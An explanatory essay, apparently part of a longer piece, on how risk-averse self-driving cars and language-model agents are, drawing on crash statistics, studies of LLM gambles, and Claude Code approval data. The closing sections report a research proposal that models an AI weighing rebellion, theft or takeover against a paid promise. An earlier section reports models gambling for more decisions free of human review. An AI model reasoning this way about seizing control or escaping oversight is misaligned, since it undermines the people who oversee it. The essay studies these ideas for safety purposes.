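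Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So a fleet can become more assertive and still be much safer than the human drivers around it.

These figures can't show whether the change in style made the cars safer or more dangerous. In late 2025 Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. The later figure of 82% also counts minor injuries, so the lower number doesn't show that the advantage shrank. A fair test would compare the old and new styles on the same streets at the same times of day. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected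 to have only about three over this distance.

Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

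The freeway failures may be unrelated to the more assertive style, but they illustrate a risk of it. A car that has learned to go around a stopped delivery truck must be able to tell the truck from a police roadblock. A more cautious car that couldn't tell them apart would probably wait behind both.

### Whether caution can be dangerous

Ludwick's complaint about passive cars is a common argument for copying human drivers. If a car is much more cautious than its neighbors, the neighbors have to brake, overtake or guess what it will do next. The number of such encounters rises quickly with the difference in speed. Suppose 1,800 cars an hour travel along a motorway lane at 70 mph. If another car holds 60 mph, the number that catch up with it each hour is

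$$\frac{1{,}800}{70} \times (70 - 60) \approx 257,$$

or one every 14 seconds. At 50 mph it would be one every 7 seconds. Each of those drivers has to slow down or change lanes. On the other hand, a car at 70 mph has 36% more energy to lose in a crash than one at 60, so the slower car's own crashes would tend to be less severe.

In a 2001 study of rural roads in South Australia, Craig Kloeden and colleagues found that cars going slower than average had a lower risk of a crash that caused injury, and that the risk rose steeply above the average speed. The best-known evidence that slow cars are dangerous comes from a 1964 study by David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. He compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers in crashes on rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic, and found that drivers going much slower or much faster than average crashed more often per mile. But his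 speeds for the crashed cars came largely from reports made afterwards, and some of the slow cars had slowed down to turn. Kloeden and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reconstructing crashes and looking at cars that were traveling freely.

Driving steadily at a modest speed therefore seems less dangerous than the argument suggests. Hesitation is more plausibly dangerous, since a car that brakes for no visible reason surprises the driver behind it. In many of the crashes reported from California's early tests of automated cars, a human driver ran into the back of the test vehicle. But people also hit the backs of ordinary cars at red lights, so a count of such crashes doesn't show how many a bolder car would have avoided. Waymo gave Bindley no data on the harm its passive cars had caused.

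Even if hesitation is dangerous, a designer can make a car more decisive without making it speed. The car can move off promptly when it has the right of way, signal early and brake smoothly. The argument for matching other drivers' speed also weakens as automated cars become more common. If they make up a third of the traffic on a road and keep to the limit, they lower the average speed, and many of the drivers behind them have to slow down too.

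### The careful and competent driver

Waymo compares its cars with typical human drivers, and the Dutch authority compared Tesla's software with other driver assistance systems. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles.

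The average driver is a lower standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while everyone else has ten. The average is then

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

crashes per million miles. A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would be 21% safer than the average driver but 50% more dangerous than a careful one. A car that beat the average by 82%, as Waymo's do, would have about 0.34 and easily pass. To fail, it would have to face careful drivers whose crash rate was less than 18% of the average.

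The standard draws on the ordinary law on careless driving, under which British courts ask whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would. The courts judge conduct as well as results, so a driver who tailgates for 20 years without an accident has still driven carelessly. A court would not excuse the tailgating just because everyone else on the motorway was doing the same. Recordings of typical drivers are therefore the wrong basis for deciding how much risk a British car should take, although they may be good for teaching it to steer.

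The Act also requires a self-driving car to travel legally, which it defines as having "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, but it sets no numerical threshold. A rare mistake about a faded sign might be acceptable, but a setting designed to exceed the speed limit probably wouldn't be. The law doesn't require the rigidity that Ludwick complained about, however. British drivers may already cross a solid white center line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so a self-driving car can legally go around the delivery truck.

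When an authorised car is driving itself, the Act generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how it drives, and makes a company responsible for the car's behavior. That gives the company a direct reason to care about the risk the car takes. These rules don't apply to Tesla's supervised software as long as the human has to monitor the road. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

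UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, uses numbers to define a careful driver. When another car cuts in, the modeled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 meters in that time. An automated system has to avoid the collisions that this driver could have avoided.

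Reaction times don't measure how willing a driver is to take risks, since an alert driver with excellent reflexes can still choose to follow too closely. The regulation therefore also sets a minimum gap to the car ahead, 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. That is less than the Highway Code's two seconds for fast roads, so regulators can agree to use a careful driver as the standard and still disagree about how far back that driver would stay.

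## The risk attitudes of language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model might book travel, edit files or manage money for its user. It has to choose between safer and riskier ways to do these jobs, usually without anything like a car's driving profile. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, point out that such an agent never observes what its user wants. It infers this from prompts, earlier conversations and past behavior, and its developer's design choices can lead it away from what the user wants. Most tests of these models include no information about a particular user, so they measure the risk attitude an agent starts with.

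### Sure amounts against even gambles

Mikaelson and colleagues measured these starting attitudes with a method economists use on people. In their basic test, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens, from 5 to 15, and an even chance of 20 tokens or none, which is worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times. If a model gambles when the sure amount is 9 but takes the sure amount when it is 10, its certainty equivalent is between the two, at about 9.5. That counts as risk neutral on this scale.

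The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models moved toward that figure. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. The smallest models' certainty equivalent first fell, from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of neutral. A firm that built a dispatching agent on GPT-4.1 and later upgraded the model could have made the agent bolder without changing its instructions.

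Answers also became less sensitive to how the researchers asked the question. Rewording the prompt or swapping the order of the options hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5's answers shifted by 0.95 tokens depending on which option came first, and by 1.46 depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. These figures measure variation, so Opus 5's higher numbers make it the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

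A model that is risk-neutral over 20 tokens may not be over larger stakes. In another test, each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its average, in dollars. As the average rose from \$10 to \$10 million, the frontier models became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at \$10, but at \$10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid the gamble. This discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 would accept about \$7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of \$5 million or \$15 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

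Mikaelson and colleagues aren't sure why the frontier models grow more cautious as stakes rise. The models may have picked up the habit from humans, or their safety training may have taught them to be careful when a decision has large consequences. Either way, a fund manager who tests an agent on \$1,000 and then gives it the whole fund will get a more cautious agent than the one they tested.

### Choosing for a person

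The same researchers told nine models that the tokens would go to the model itself, to a human or to another AI. When choosing for someone else, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Five models treated the recipients differently. The table gives their certainty equivalents (lower numbers mean more caution).

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
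| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

All five models were at least as cautious when a person received the tokens as when any other recipient did, although Llama only moved from slightly risk seeking to risk neutral. The other four (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B) scored about 9.5 whoever received the tokens.

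The extra caution can't have come from a user, because the prompts didn't describe one. These models seem to treat people in general as risk-averse. Most people are when choosing for themselves, but people don't consistently become more cautious when choosing for others. An agent that is supposed to be its user's proxy needs information about that user, because Kimi K3's default would be too timid for a bold user and GPT-5.6 Sol's too bold for a cautious one.

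Giving the tokens real-world value made most models more risk-averse. When each token was worth \$10 to a person, Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not change.

### Calculation or character

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* suggests that models have acquired something like stable personalities from human feedback and the human decisions in their training data. Mikaelson and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for most of the newer models, that these models calculate expected values and choose the option with the higher one. The calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so this would explain why the models became risk-neutral and stable at about the same time.

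Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw the options side by side or wrote out their reasoning. Both make expected value easier to calculate, but most of the older models could already calculate it. Two other language models classified the reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. All but three of the models studied had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and the stated value was rarely wrong. The older models had usually given the details of the scenario more weight than the numbers. Newer models paid less attention to those details. Among choices that followed expected value, the share in which the model never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

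The details of a scenario can matter, however. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fixed return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6% over the gamble, which averages 7%. Its stated reason was that pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. The dispatcher with perishable cargo reasons the same way, and a risk-neutral manager could agree. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious about the pension, but in nearly every other scenario they chose by the numbers alone.

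Another scenario offered the model more independence through a gamble with an even chance of making 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review, an average of 45. Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is accurate, its choice shows little about risk, since an agent that doesn't want more independence has no reason to gamble for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average was higher.

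A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge. They did not try to separate dislike of risk from a belief that extra money or tokens are worth less than what one already has. All their gambles had even odds, so the results may not show how an agent would treat a 1% chance of losing 800 minutes. An agent may also behave differently when it controls a bank account than when it answers questions about lotteries.

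Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer too often to be scored. Its refusals depended heavily on wording, so they are weak evidence of extreme caution. It refused the question about independence 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option did.

### Side effects of alignment training

Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this can also make them more cautious with money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models and then gave five of them extra training on examples of ethical answers. Mistral-7B, which had the least ethical training to begin with, provides the clearest example. In one test it could bet any part of \$10 on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet gains

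$$0.33 \times 2.5 - 0.67 \times 1 = 0.155$$

dollars on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet all \$10. The original Mistral bet \$5.65 on average, and the version trained on all three qualities bet \$1.05. With \$100 to bet, the averages were \$58.75 and nothing. Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%.

They also argue that this caution is hard to undo. When they told the models to love risk, the original Mistral bet \$8.16 and the fully trained version still bet nothing. But a version trained only to be harmless bet \$9.00 when told to love risk and \$0.10 when told to avoid it, so it responded to instructions more than the original did. The fully trained version had learned from fewer than 200 examples, and may have picked up a habit of answering zero in this game rather than an attitude to risk.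 It did invest in a more realistic investment task, though the instructions had little effect on the amount.

Alignment training does not always make a model risk-averse. Developers train today's frontier models extensively for safety, yet most of those that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk-neutral at low stakes.

Caution can also affect a model's forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues used versions of Mistral to predict how much companies would invest, based on transcripts of their earnings calls. Light or moderate alignment training sometimes made the predictions more accurate, but heavy training made them consistently too low. This bias is harder for a user to notice than a cautious recommendation. An investor who receives a low forecast may think they are applying only their own attitude to risk, when the forecast already reflects the model's caution.

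### Telling an agent how much risk to take

Users can tell an agent to be cautious or bold, and agents respond, but not always sensibly. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested this with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Cautious and bold bidders alike do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Yet telling models to be risk averse increased their average underbidding from 2.67 to 4.71. Claude 3.5 Haiku, told to seek risk, overbid by 8.40.

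The models made a similar mistake in a matching procedure where participants do best by ranking their options honestly. Telling them to avoid risk raised their error rate from 4.2% to about 18.8%, so a user who asked for caution would have received worse results and no extra safety.

Setting a precise level of risk is harder still. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o was close to risk neutral. Giving it a personality changed how much risk it took, but prompts had limited success in producing specific risk behaviors. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied how far a model's risk aversion can be manipulated and whether models can reproduce human risk attitudes, including differences between men and women. It concluded that model design has to improve before AI systems can replicate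 human risk preferences accurately.

Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that models are especially poor at following uncommon preferences. If so, instructions work least well for users with unusual risk attitudes, who need them most because the default may already satisfy someone with a typical attitude.

### Approval without review

An agent could also learn from the actions its user allows. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic figures reported by the website Hyrax, users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they were careless or accepted much risk, because careful users would also have approved 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

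A test in the same report is more informative. Human testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked only 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who had knowingly accepted the risk would have little reason to accept so much more of it later in the session. Growing trust may explain some of the decline, because 50 harmless requests are weak evidence that the next will be harmless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the decline to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

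Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they were willing to say no when they had something substantial to read. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Turning approvals off is better evidence of accepted risk than clicking through them, because the user must do it deliberately. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. Some of them may have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble, which can be just as careful.

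The increase doesn't necessarily mean individual users became bolder. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

An agent trained on approval clicks would learn that its user accepts nearly every dangerous command, and accepts more of them late in the day, so it would be copying the user's tiredness. The plans users reject, the settings they choose and the actions they later reverse would be better evidence of how much risk they want to take.

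Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced that, from August 14, 2026, an automatic classifier would screen the agent's actions by default in new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large organisations still had to opt in. In the test that Hyrax describes, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 910 for the human testers, and its performance did not decline during a session.

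That is a large improvement in safety, and it also moves the decision about acceptable risk from the user to the developer, since Anthropic's classifier now sets the threshold for anyone who keeps the default. This overrides users' own choices, though many would probably prefer it to their own inattentive clicking.

### Making AIs cautious about their own resources

A developer may also want an agent to have a particular attitude to risk for reasons unrelated to its user. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk averse about their own money and computing power. They worry that a future AI might develop goals its developers never intended and try to seize control to achieve them. People could pay a risk-averse AI not to try.

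They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth $w$ is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the AI more cautious. In the main example, $\alpha$ is 0.01 per dollar, so the AI would take \$40 for certain over an even chance of \$100 or nothing. Its utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Even if success brought unlimited wealth, rebelling would be worth at most 0.5. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars for cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice if

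$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which is true for any payment above about \$393. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs about rebellion would want more than half of the universe's resources.

This is very different from being cautious on a user's behalf. Suppose a user could take an even chance of \$10,000 or nothing. An agent that applied the same formula to the user's money would value the gamble at only \$69, so it would choose a certain \$70 over a gamble worth \$5,000 on average. Almost no user would want that. Forethought argues that AIs with this attitude can still be useful. It points out that people are usually cautious about their own money and often disagree with their employers, but still do useful work for pay. For example, a human dispatcher can keep all their savings in the bank and still send the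 firm's vehicles down the route that is best on average.

The risk aversion doesn't have to be so extreme. With an $\alpha$ of 0.000001, an AI would be almost risk neutral about gambles of around \$1,000, and buying its cooperation in the same example would take about \$3.9 million. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. If the AI in the main example could steal \$10 with 99% certainty, it would still prefer a 51% chance of \$394, but an AI at least about seven times as risk averse would steal the \$10.

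Today's models are much less risk-averse than even the milder version calls for. An AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.000001 would accept a sure payment 43% below the average rather than take an even chance of \$5 million or \$15 million. The most cautious frontier model in Mikaelson and colleagues' test of stakes accepted 24% less than the average. Most models were also close to risk-neutral about tokens for themselves, which is the attitude Forethought wants to avoid.

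### Objections to the proposal

Because the AI's utility has a ceiling, no payment is large enough to dissuade it from rebelling once it considers a successful rebellion more likely than being paid. Forethought accepts this, but expects less powerful AIs to come first and hopes to pay them to reveal their real goals and help with safety research. That depends on the AIs trusting people to pay, and people would need to keep their promises for long enough to earn that trust.

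Training may not work reliably either. Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but its caution has to hold when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then tested it on astronomically high-stakes ones. It chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods. This generalization is striking, but a safeguard against takeover would be inadequate if it failed in three cases out of ten, and Zhang and colleagues say the training is not yet reliable enough.

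Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used a description of a character instead of examples of correct choices. They gave one copy of a model a first-person description of an agent that is risk averse about its resources, then trained a second copy to respond as the first did without the description. Statements about what the agent is like worked better than rules about what to do. The method worked well on two Gemma models. Two Qwen models learned less on average, though their best versions handled unfamiliar question formats better than models trained on examples.

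The training had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model turned down favorable gambles that it should have accepted. Some of the caution also spread to decisions about other people's money, though more weakly than to decisions about computing time. A developer who adopted Forethought's proposal would need to test separately how an agent treats risks to its own resources and risks to its user's, because training aimed at the first can change the second.
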